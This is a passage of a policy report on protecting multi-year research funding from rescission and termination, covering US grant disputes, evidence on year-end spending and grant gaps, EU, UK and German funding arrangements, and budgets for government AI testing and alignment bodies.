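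A standing source of funding has the same weakness, because executive officials may decline to use it. In 2025 the administration tried to halt the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve. By September 2026, three federal judges had ruled against that attempt (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

### What a signed grant adds

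Once an agency signs a grant, it can keep paying the recipient until the account closes, and a pocket rescission can't cancel the money. The recipient can also take the signed agreement to court.

Agencies can weaken this protection by ending the grant. Money the recipient has not yet earned then returns to the uncommitted balance, where Congress can rescind it. If the appropriation has already expired, the agency generally can't use that balance for a new grant program.

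A signed grant agreement may do little to guarantee payment. For example, EPA had committed more than $1.5 billion to Community Change Grants for local environmental projects. In early 2025 the agency decided to end the program, stopped paying recipients and later terminated the grants. Congress then canceled the uncommitted money in the wider environmental justice program.

GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to the Administration of Community Change Grants* (October 2026) found that EPA had violated the act in two ways. EPA withheld payments after deciding to end the program, and it withheld money from obligation by terminating the grants. GAO therefore treats some grant terminations as impoundments, even when the agency had already committed the money.

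Courts have also ruled against many terminations, but winning doesn't always restart the payments. In June 2026 a judge voided EPA's guidance for ending the wider $2.8 billion program but didn't order the agency to resume the program (Dalban, 2026, *Trump’s EPA Unlawfully Cancelled Environmental Justice Grants, Judge Rules*). EPA had stopped the payments more than a year earlier.

The next month a federal judge in Massachusetts barred the administration from citing changed priorities to end billions of dollars in grants (Gillies 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). A Washington judge held that EPA had no authority to end its $7 billion solar program or 60 of its grants (Law360, *DC Judge Rules EPA Wrongly Nixed $7B Solar Program*). *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman 2026) covers rulings on canceled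 teacher-training grants and withheld money for education research.

Research is especially vulnerable to long interruptions. NIH terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025, according to GAO. A laboratory that wins its money back after a year may have lost its staff by then, and it can't recover the measurements it missed.

### Limits Congress could write

Members of both parties objected to the September 2026 cancellation. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said lawmakers were "already looking at language" for the 2027 spending bills to counter pocket rescissions (Roll Call, *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations*, 2026). Lisa Murkowski, another senior Republican appropriator, wanted to revisit the 1974 act and warned against relying on the courts.

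Other Republicans disagreed. John Kennedy of Louisiana called the canceled items wasteful and said he was glad Vought was cutting them, since Congress had not. Because Republicans had blocked earlier limits, Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that they would accept new ones.

Congress wrote some limits into its 2026 spending laws. It set deadlines for agencies to send out grants for a few programs, told certain agencies to keep enough staff, and required some of them to disclose terminations. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that these measures sometimes helped the programs they covered but left others exposed. It adds that the administration frequently ignored instructions that appeared only in committee reports. The think tank wants enforceable, government-wide limits in the text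 of the law. The 2027 bills were still unfinished at the end of November, so Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to amend the 1974 act. Congress could forbid special messages late in the fiscal year, or require the executive to release money in time for agencies to spend it sensibly. It could have agencies record money proposed for rescission as committed, so that the money would not expire uncommitted. It could shorten GAO's 25-day wait or expressly let private parties sue. Congress could instead write the president's power to make pocket rescissions into law.

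A ban on late messages would stop the September tactic but not a delay like the one at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, where HHS sent no message. A deadline for awarding grants would cover both. For example, Congress could give NIST no-year money and require it to award at least $80 million by June 30 each year. If NIST missed the date, plaintiffs could point to a clear violation, and the money would still be available for a court to release. However, in a year with few good proposals, NIST would have to fund weak ones or break the law.

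## Does longer funding improve research, and what oversight is lost?

Most appropriations expire on September 30, a deadline that can push agencies into weak projects. Giving agencies longer to commit the money seems to reduce this waste, and two or three years may be long enough. The evidence that longer funding improves the research itself comes from grants to laboratories, and an agency with ten years of secure money could still give its researchers short grants or pay them late.

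### The September rush

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined 14.6 million federal contracts, worth $2.6 trillion, from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks.

One explanation for wasteful year-end spending is that an agency can't predict in October what it will need the next summer, so it holds some money back. If no urgent need appears, it buys things that are worth less than they cost, because it will lose whatever it hasn't committed by the end of September. Late budgets add to year-end spending. When Congress passed appropriations ten weeks late, about the average at the time, the final month's share of the year's spending rose by about 1 percentage point.

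Liebman and Mahoney tested whether the late purchases were worse by using the government's own ratings of 686 large information technology projects, which together cost $130 billion. The ratings ran from 0 to 10 and combined data on cost and schedule with a judgment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year scored one point lower on average. Projects rated below 4 received 48.7 percent of last-week spending, compared with 8.6 percent of spending during the rest of the year.

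A few very large projects account for much of that gap. If each project counts equally, 10.6 percent of last-week projects had such low ratings, compared with 5.7 percent of the others. The American Economic Association, which published a revised version of the study in 2017, reports a similar pattern, with 26 percent of last-week projects in the lowest categories, compared with 3 percent of the rest. The low scores are partly subjective because they came from information officers' judgments rather than recorded overruns or delays.

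Since 1992 the Justice Department has been able to move unused money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund that it can spend on technology and similar projects for up to five years. It spent 3.4 percent of its technology money in the last week of the year, while other agencies spent 12.1 percent. For everything else it bought, its last-week share was 9.3 percent, slightly above the 8.5 percent at other agencies. The power to carry money over is the likely cause of the low technology share, because better planning in general would have lowered the other share too.

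There is very little evidence that this also improved quality. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the department's highest rating.

Liebman and Mahoney also simulated what would happen if agencies could carry over all their unused money. They estimated that Congress could then cut agencies' budgets by 13 percent and get the same value from the spending. Two-year budgets would achieve 70 percent of the gain from unlimited carry-over, and three-year budgets 90 percent. On these figures, a ten-year appropriation would reduce year-end waste only slightly more than a three-year one. The simulation covers the timing of purchases but leaves out anything researchers might gain from planning further ahead.

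The gains also depend on how Congress responds to carryover. If appropriators reduced each new budget by the amount an agency carried over, the agency would do better to spend everything in September, as before. Congress treated the BRAIN Initiative's extra money roughly this way when it cut the program's base funding. In the simulation, however, even a 25 percent chance that Congress would leave the leftover money alone produced more than half of the full gain.

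These findings concern contracts, and research grants may suffer less from a September rush. Reviewers score grant applications months in advance, so an agency can have good proposals waiting when it finds spare money late in the year.

### When a laboratory's grant runs late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens to a laboratory's staff when its NIH money arrives late. It linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data for about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each depended on a single R01, NIH's standard research grant. It then compared the careers of people in laboratories that had a funding gap of more than 30 days with those of people in laboratories funded continuously.

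A funding gap increased a person's chance of no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of the people who stopped working in the country because of a gap appeared to have left permanently. Laboratories with more than one grant showed no such effect, presumably because they could pay people from another grant while they waited.

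NIH didn't assign the gaps at random, so laboratories whose money came late may have differed from the others in some way the comparison doesn't account for. Still, the comparison is probably the strongest evidence that interruptions harm research, because it is based on what people did rather than what they said they might do.

Longer appropriations for NIH would prevent some of these gaps. Tham and colleagues found that late federal budgets delay the grants that laboratories have to compete for, and money NIH already held could pay for those grants on time. The 43-day shutdown in 2025 had a much larger effect. By the end of that November, NIH had committed only about 5 percent of what it had committed by the same point in each of the previous two years, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). But longer appropriations wouldn't prevent gaps caused by slow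 reviews or by the failure of a laboratory's first application for renewal.

Early studies of the 2025 disruptions suggest that they affected the most fragile laboratories. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, counted 2,291 active grants that NIH terminated that year, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Some researchers later got their grants back. According to Higher Ed Dive's account of the study, women and early-career researchers were more likely to depend on a single grant. Tham and colleagues found that people left this kind of laboratory even after delays, which are milder than terminations.

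It is too early to know how many people the terminations will drive out of research, but surveys show that many scientists are worried. In *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, a survey of about 1,900 scientists with NIH career development awards, 42 percent reported disruptions to their funding and 18 percent called them significant. Another 55 percent had no disruption but worried about one. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, found that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Some who expect to leave will probably stay, since moving abroad or changing careers is hard.

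### Long grants that tolerate failure

The best-known evidence for long grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that funds biomedical scientists. HHMI appoints investigators for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH usually funds a defined project and is less forgiving when a scientist applies to renew it.

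*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared changes in the output of 73 HHMI investigators with changes in the output of NIH-funded scientists who had similar early achievements, including prizes. The comparison gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI investigators published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, and an estimated 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They were also more likely to move into new subjects.

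Longer funding may explain only part of that difference. HHMI support also brought prestige, generous budgets and freedom from a fixed project plan, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of longer funding. HHMI also chose investigators it expected to do unusually well, and the adjustments may not fully correct for this. According to the research blog Nintil, the effect is probably too large to be true, and Azoulay himself was unsure how well the model would work beyond a small elite.

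NIH could try longer funding without a ten-year appropriation from Congress, because it can already award grants lasting several years from one year's money. It would have to be willing to evaluate scientists less often and spend more on each one, which means funding fewer of them unless its budget grows.

### What happened when NIH paid in advance

NIH recently tested one version of that trade-off. Until 2025, it approved most research grants for several years, often four or five, but paid for them one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) explains that NIH was not legally obliged to pay for the later years, although it normally did. In 2025, NIH began paying for many more grants in full at the start.

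The advocacy group ACT for NIH (2025) attributes NIH's policy of prepaying grants to OMB. In *Alert*, the public administration scholar Moynihan (2025) objected that the administration had made the change without Congress's consent. NIH said it made the change for flexibility, because grants from earlier years take up much of each new appropriation and prepaid grants don't.

ACT for NIH uses a four-year, $2 million grant to show how paying in advance reduces the number of grants NIH can start. With $2 million, NIH can start four such grants if it pays $500,000 a year for each, but only one if it pays the full amount in advance.

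The loss is temporary if the budget stays level. Suppose an agency has $800 million a year and starts 400 of these grants annually. At any time it has 1,600 grants running and spends $600 million of each year's budget on those from earlier years. The table shows what happens if it pays for every new grant in advance but keeps paying yearly for the old ones.

| Year | Spent on old grants, $ millions | New grants | Grants running |
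|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 600 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 600 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 7 | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |

The agency starts 600 fewer grants during the first three years and never makes them up. Those grants would have cost $1.2 billion, the same amount that the agency now has committed at the end of each year to the later years of its current grants. In effect, the laboratories that won grants have a $1.2 billion reserve because other laboratories did not receive those 600 grants.

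NIH made only part of this change, so its new awards fell by much less than three-quarters. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the figures for research project grants, the agency's main category.

| Research project grants | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55,418 | 62,592 | +12.9% |
| New and renewed awards | 10,265 | 8,161 | −20.5% |
| Share of applications that succeeded | 18.5% | 13.0% | −5.5 points |
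| Total spending, including continuing grants | $25.7 billion | $26.5 billion | +3.0% |

The rise in applications would have lowered the success rate to 16.4 percent even if NIH had made as many awards as in 2024. The fall in awards lowered the rate by another 3.4 points.

NIH attributes the drop in awards partly to paying for grants in advance. AAMC estimates that prepaid grants rose from 10 percent of new and renewed project awards in 2024 to 25 percent in 2025, and that their cost rose by about $1.1 billion. Years after the first account for half the cost of a two-year grant and three-quarters of the cost of a four-year grant. If they accounted for between half and three-quarters of the extra $1.1 billion, that share could instead have paid for the first year of roughly 900 to 1,400 more grants, at the 2024 average of $620,000. That is about two-fifths to two-thirds of the 2,104 awards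 lost. This rough estimate suggests that paying in advance was a major cause of the drop, though perhaps not the only one.

The spending deadline seems to have encouraged the policy of prepaying grants. NIH's commitments ran about 20 percent behind the previous year's from May through July 2025, and it then had to use the rest of its budget by September 30. AAMC found that NIH relied on prepaid grants to do this in the three months before the deadline. If the money had been available for two years, NIH could have carried some of it into 2026 and started more grants. But the deadline may be why the money reached laboratories at all, given how slowly NIH had been awarding it.

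Level funding for NIH did little to help scientists who needed new grants. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* examined grants to members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, whose total NIH funding was about the same in 2024 and 2025. Their new and renewed awards fell by 51 percent, while funding for existing projects rose by 10 percent, mostly because NIH extended some of them for several years at once. According to ACT for NIH, the National Cancer Institute awarded about 400 grants when it had expected to award 700.

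Younger scientists also did badly at first. The NIH grant success rate for investigators within ten years of their graduate degree fell from 26 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

The number of NIH awards recovered in 2026, even though 22 percent of new and renewed project awards were still prepaid. After a 19 percent fall in 2025, NIH made 15,680 new and renewed awards of all types, only 2 percent fewer than in 2024. It also funded 1,648 early-stage investigators, a record and 25 percent above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026).

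The example predicts part of this, since the grants that NIH prepaid in 2025 needed no money in 2026. NIH also shifted toward small two-year exploratory grants, which cost much less to prepay and made up 56 percent of prepaid project awards in 2026. The total number of grants, including yearly renewals, kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. That count may exaggerate the loss, because it includes a prepaid grant only once but a yearly grant every time NIH renews it.

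It is unclear how much safer the prepaid laboratories are. Under the old system, yearly renewal was almost automatic. NIH ended fewer than six grants early between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited by the Congressional Research Service. Paying in advance would have added little security in those years. It protects laboratories more when Congress may cut the next budget or the president may withhold it, but NIH can still terminate a prepaid grant.

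### The case for yearly control

Critics of longer funding worry that if agencies don't have to ask Congress for money every year, they will let funds sit unused, failing projects will survive longer, and new priorities will have to wait until old commitments run out.

The Justice Department carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006. In a 2008 report, Senator Tom Coburn argued that the department should return the money to taxpayers, writing, "Every year the Department ends the year with billions of unspent dollars." The unspent CHIPS research money is a larger example of the same problem.

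Limiting how much an agency may carry over answers much of this objection. The Justice Department's limit of 4 percent was enough to avoid a September rush in technology spending, and Canada lets its agencies keep up to 5 percent. A time limit might work too. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulation, letting agencies use leftover money for only the first four months of the next year produced 90 percent of the gain from unlimited carry-over. These limits suit an agency with a regular budget, but they can't do much for a program that receives ten years of money on its first day, because that arrangement is meant to give the program a large balance.

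It is harder to assess whether longer funding would keep failing projects going. Liebman and Mahoney concede that a year-end deadline may help by forcing agencies to finish projects that would otherwise drift. Yearly funding also lets NIH stop paying a laboratory that isn't making progress. But NIH used to renew most grants through their final year, so either few projects were failing or the yearly check rarely caught them. In either case, removing the check would do little harm.

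Scheduled reviews could replace the oversight lost with longer funding. HHMI gave its investigators long funding but reviewed them periodically and could end their support. Their results show that scientists can do excellent work with infrequent reviews, but not whether those reviews identified failure well. The NIH scientists they were compared with faced more frequent and stricter reviews and produced fewer highly cited papers.

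Congress or an agency can also release money in stages. In the earlier example, the agency could pay for two years of each new grant at the start and the other two after a review. It would start 200 grants in the first year instead of 100, and could stop the weakest halfway. Project BioShield's contract with VaxGen shows this can work, since the health department lost very little money when the vaccine failed. But whoever approves the next payment can also withhold it for reasons other than poor performance. One packaging company in the CHIPS program met its milestones and still wasn't paid.

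A ten-year appropriation leaves later Congresses less room for new priorities, because they must cancel money to move it, but the agency remains fairly free to choose among projects. Prepaid grants give the agency's director more room over time. In the example, the director starts out with $200 million a year that isn't already promised to old grants, and from the fourth year on can spend the full $800 million on new ones. A new director could therefore change the research program much faster than before, which is an advantage if the new priorities are good and a danger if they aren't.

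Reporting requirements are the mildest response to lost oversight, and the evidence that they work is weak. In its 2026 spending law, Congress required HHS to notify it after terminating a grant or declining to continue one. It also asked NIH for several reports on prepaid grants, expressing "strong concern" about the grants' effect on success rates. The reports may help Congress decide what to do next, but nothing so far suggests that they have changed how NIH awards money.

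In the same law, Congress set a firmer limit by barring NIH from spending more on multi-year awards in 2026 than it had in 2025. NIH was well ahead of its 2025 pace for most of the year, but it didn't repeat the late surge of 2025. AAMC estimates that it finished the year at $1.9 billion for new and renewed project grants, down from $2.1 billion in 2025.

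## How do other governments commit research money for longer?

Most other governments also vote on spending every year, but multi-year, no-year and mandatory appropriations would protect research less in many of them than in the United States, because fewer separate bodies could block a cancellation. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the cabinet governs because it has a majority in the elected chamber, and that majority passes its budget. A British government would therefore normally have the votes to cancel ten years of research money.

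Parliamentary governments also have less need for protection against late budgets. Germany's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the country had no 2025 federal budget until the following autumn. There was no shutdown, because the constitution lets the government keep existing institutions running without a budget. The main risk to a long research program is that a later government changes its mind. Some governments try to reduce that risk by making a public promise, and others by making an agreement with other governments.

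| Arrangement | What is fixed | For how long | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU seven-year budget | Yearly spending ceilings, and a total for each program | 2021–2027 | All 27 governments and the European Parliament for the ceilings; yearly negotiators for each program's share |
| UK ten-year research funding | A minimum sum in a funding agreement | Usually ten years | The department that made the award |
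| German research pact | An increase of 3 percent a year | 2021–2030 | The federal government and 16 states, whose legislatures still vote the money each year |

### The European Union's seven-year budget

The EU's multiannual financial framework is a law that caps annual spending in each broad category. The EU treaty requires it to cover at least five years, and in practice it covers seven. All 27 national governments must approve it in the Council, and the European Parliament must consent. Changing the caps partway through also requires all 27 governments to agree.

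A separate law gives the EU's research program, Horizon Europe, a total for the same seven years. For 2021–2027 this was €95.5 billion, according to EERA's *EU budget and Horizon Europe discussions progress swiftly ahead of intense negotiations* (2025). The EU institutions have agreed not to depart from a program's total by more than 15 percent unless lasting new circumstances justify it. The Council and Parliament still have to provide the money in yearly budgets, so the arrangement is more like a set of American spending caps combined with an unusually strong authorization than like an advance appropriation.

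Horizon Europe's funding also depends on the yearly negotiations. For 2027, the Council proposed cutting €231.5 million from the €12.8 billion requested by the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to Science|Business' *EU governments say they want to reduce spending*. The cut is only 1.8 percent of the program, but it makes up almost a quarter of the Council's overall reduction, while Horizon Europe accounts for less than 7 percent of the EU budget. The Council wanted to avoid "excessive increases" and keep money free for crises.

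Parliament usually resists such cuts. The Council proposed taking €211 million from Horizon Europe's 2026 budget, and in October 2025 members of Parliament voted to reverse the Council's cuts to research, according to Science|Business' *MEPs want to reverse cuts proposed by the Council*. The final budget gave the program €20 million more than the Commission had requested.

Parliament could not prevent a larger cut in the middle of the seven years. In February 2024 the 27 governments revised the framework, mainly to provide €50 billion for Ukraine. To help pay for the revision, they took money from existing programs, including €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe, about 2 percent of its total. Any one government could have vetoed the deal. Hungary delayed it for several weeks over the aid to Ukraine, but no government used its veto to save the research money, which would have meant blocking the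 whole package.

Inflation probably cost researchers more than the cut did. The framework's ceilings rise by a fixed 2 percent a year, while consumer prices in the EU rose by 9.2 percent in 2022 and 6.4 percent in 2023. If research costs rose as fast as consumer prices, money that grew by 2 percent a year lost about a tenth of its buying power in those two years. Raising the ceilings to compensate would have required unanimity, as lowering them would.

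### The talks on 2028–2034

The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, and the European Parliament's industry and research committee wants €200 billion. *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the committee's figure as €177 billion in 2025 prices. By the same conversion, the Commission's proposal is worth about €155 billion, so part of the program's apparent near-doubling is an allowance for inflation.

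Governments, by contrast, have been moving toward a smaller budget. News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, suggested just under €168 billion for Horizon Europe. ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026) says the Council agreed that month on the rules it wants for the program but postponed the decision on funding. The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports that in November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, proposed a compromise 10 percent below the Commission's plan for the whole EU budget. If Horizon Europe were also cut by 10 percent, it would receive about €158 billion, still 65 percent more than its original total for 2021–2027 before adjusting for inflation.

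The leaders met in late November without reaching a deal. The Irish Times described them as "light years away" from one (*EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal*, 2026), and Euronews reported serious doubt that they would agree by the end of the year (*What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have threatened to withhold their consent unless the budget grows (Euronews, *MEPs warn Costa*, 2026).

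The governments still have a year to agree, because the current framework runs until the end of 2027. If they miss that date too, the treaty extends the 2027 ceilings until they agree. However, the law that creates Horizon Europe also ends in 2027, so new grants could be delayed even though the ceilings leave room for them. The EU was also late with the current law, adopting it in April 2021, four months after the program was due to start. According to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026), seven university and research groups have asked for the first calls for proposals to open on time in January 2028. They have also asked for "predictable annual funding", which a seven-year total doesn't guarantee.

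Countries outside the EU that pay to take part also face this uncertainty. The UK's science department has set aside £2.2 billion a year for EU programs in 2028/29 and 2029/30, but will review the sum once it knows what the new programs cost and cover.

### Britain's ten-year promises

In May 2025 the British government invited its departments to promise selected research bodies money for about ten years. The rules are in *Awarding ten-year R&D funding* (2025), which lists four possible grounds for an award:

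- The body has national infrastructure or core capabilities that short funding cycles would hold back.
- It needs to attract, train or keep skilled researchers.
- It could take part in international collaborations that would otherwise not happen.
- It needs long partnerships with industry or charities.

A body need not meet all four. In *Ten-year R&D budgets*, written for the advocacy group Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), Derby (2025) pointed out that the period can also be longer or shorter than ten years and that the government has set no minimum award.

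British governments plan departmental budgets in spending reviews, and the latest one covers research budgets up to 2029/30. Beyond that period, the government promises only a minimum level of funding for a ten-year award, though the recipient can ask for more at each later review. The government can withdraw even the minimum, because every agreement must let it end the agreement early without either side being at fault and recover money it has already paid, including anything unspent. Officials must also word their announcements so that nobody can claim a right to the full ten years beyond what the agreement provides.

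Unlike the Natcast agreement, these awards hardly bind the government, but they may still help. A laboratory that expects to exist in eight years can recruit and plan differently, even if its expectation rests on a promise. The rules also address two problems that hurt the BRAIN Initiative. Departments should review each award at least two years before it ends, to avoid a funding cliff, and should not use ten-year money to replace competitive grants. They should also limit the share of their research budget that they promise. Under a 10 percent limit, a department with £100 million a year for research could commit at most £10 million of it to ten-year awards.

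The first body chosen was the National Quantum Computing Centre near Oxford, which is due to house 12 quantum computers (UKRI, *Ten-year backing for NQCC gives certainty to quantum computing*). The government announced the centre's settlement in June 2025 as part of a £670 million package for quantum computing (*Tech innovators backed to set up and scale up in Britain*). The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge followed in July, according to Gowling WLG's *Supporting growth*. The government also promised £2.3 billion for aerospace research up to 2035, extending an existing program (Warwick, *UK Makes 10-Year Commitment To Continue Funding Aerospace R&D*).

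The quantum package is heavily weighted toward the four years to 2029/30, which get more than £500 million, according to techUK's *How the UK is backing quantum*. The rest would come to less than £30 million a year if spread over the following six years, compared with more than £125 million a year in the first four. The government will probably add to it, but for now funding for the later years depends on the next spending review, much as it would have without a ten-year settlement.

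Other British research budgets are even less fixed. The science department, DSIT, published allocations for the four years to 2029/30, including a flat £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute, but asked readers to treat the figures "as a guide" (DSIT, 2025). It plans to move money away from programs that underspend or underperform. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, attached the same warning to its own four-year figures in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

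UKRI has since announced significant cuts to shared facilities at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which hosts the quantum centre (CaSE's *Criteria for ten-year R&D funding announced*). UKRI's engineering council, which helps run the centre, paused a scheme of large grants in fields that include quantum technologies, and its medical council also paused many grants (University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*). These decisions leave the promise to the quantum centre intact, but the centre's computers are meant for outside users, and university researchers need their own grants to use them.

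### Germany's pact with its states

Germany's Pact for Research and Innovation covers five organizations that the federal government and the 16 states fund jointly. The German Research Foundation awards grants, mostly to university researchers. The other four, the Max Planck Society, the Helmholtz Association, the Leibniz Association and the Fraunhofer Society, run research institutes.

They made the first pact in 2005 and promised increases of at least 3 percent a year from 2006 to 2010. The next pact promised 5 percent a year until 2015, and the third 3 percent until 2020. In 2019 the governments agreed on 3 percent a year from 2021 to 2030. At that rate, an organization that received €100 million in 2020 will receive €134 million in 2030.

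The pact is legally weaker than an American advance appropriation because it provides no money itself, and the federal and state legislatures still have to approve each year's funding. A Bundestag majority could therefore spend less on the Max Planck Society in the next budget.

Joint funding makes withholding money less attractive. The federal government and the states each pay roughly half of the Max Planck Society's basic budget. If the federal government withheld €10 million and the states kept to the agreed ratio, the society would lose €20 million. State leaders would have good reason to object, since the institutes employ people in their states and bring in federal money, and the federal government needs the states' cooperation on many other matters.

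The pact has held through three changes of chancellor. Its hardest fiscal test came in November 2023, when the Constitutional Court struck down €60 billion of federal borrowing authority and forced the government to rewrite its 2024 budget, but the research organizations still got their 3 percent increase. As in the EU, inflation eroded the funding. German consumer prices rose 6.9 percent in 2022 and 5.9 percent in 2023, so two increases of 3 percent left the organizations with about 6 percent less buying power than before.

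### Do agreements between governments hold better?

Judging by the figures alone, the two joint arrangements have done well. Horizon Europe kept about 98 percent of its seven-year total after the 2024 cut, and Germany's organizations received the increases they were promised. The American Prevention and Public Health Fund, which Congress could cut by itself, received 53 percent of the money originally scheduled.

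But Congress also paid the Cures Act schedule in full, with no other government involved. Britain also kept a research promise under pressure. In 2010, while cutting most departments, a new coalition government promised to hold the main science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years, and it did. The promise didn't cover buildings and equipment, where spending was cut deeply at first. The coalition served a full term, so there was no change of government during those four years. The ten-year awards will go through one if they last, but they are less than two years old and can't yet be compared with the German pact.

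Governments may also sign long agreements mainly for research they already want to fund. All the large parties that have governed Germany since 2005 have supported the pact, so it has never faced a majority like the one that closed the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The EU is a better test because the Council regularly tries to spend less on research than the Commission proposes. The elected Parliament, which has a formal role in the budget, seems to have protected the program in ordinary years at least as much as the seven-year law did.

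Joint agreements probably hold somewhat better, because a government that wants to cut has to answer to partners who are also paying. But the evidence comes from only two cases, and neither involved a government determined to end the research. Needing the partners' agreement also makes renewal harder. One EU government can block the next seven-year framework, and Germany's federal government and 16 states must agree on a new pact before the current one ends in 2030.

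## How far could these devices protect a decade of AI preparation work?

AI preparation work is the research, testing, institutions and infrastructure that should be ready before companies build or release more capable AI systems. The main federal body for it is a small center at NIST that tests AI models. The center was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

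### What governments spend now

Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research for fiscal year 2026 and let it spend up to $10 million of that on the center, according to the statement explaining the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the laboratory account, which pays for the center, already has no expiry date. In 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI. It carried over the rest and planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. But Congress must still vote each year to give the center more money.

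The administration wants to raise the center's budget to $27 million in 2027, although it would cut NIST's laboratories as a whole by 14 percent. (*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million.) The increase would pay for 34 more positions. NIST expects to publish 12 test reports a year by 2029 with the extra money and five without it. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members also urged appropriators to prioritize this work.

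The stopgap law holds agencies at their 2026 rates for now, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, told reporters in November that he expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, Trapnell reported. If he is right, any increase may not reach the center until almost halfway through the fiscal year.

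Yearly votes can also save a program. NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, pays its centers under five-year agreements. Despite those agreements, the president's 2027 budget would end the program's $175 million in federal funding and use $6 million in leftover money to close it. The House bill keeps the $175 million. Congress also preserved most core research funding for 2026 against proposed cuts, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

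Some other federal funding for AI is much larger but serves a different purpose. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the administration pledged the money in July to expand the use of AI in government-backed science. Using AI to discover new materials, for example, does little to show whether the AI itself is safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger budget and a longer funding plan. It received £66 million in 2025/26 and expects £60 million a year for the next four years, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes as enough to maintain its current operations. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the final year's £60 million will buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget did. The institute is a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*,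 so ministers could probably reorganize it without a new law.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and has more than £15 million for research grants. It also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The Alignment Project has more than £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Having several funders makes it less vulnerable to a cut by any one of them, but a company could stop contributing if the research threatened its business.

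### Money in the bills and pause proposals

In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the American center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice the center's current budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year.

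The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it because he did not yet know how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

The committee voted 29 to 0 for another Obernolte bill, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The program began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing and data. Obernolte worried that without such access, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies.

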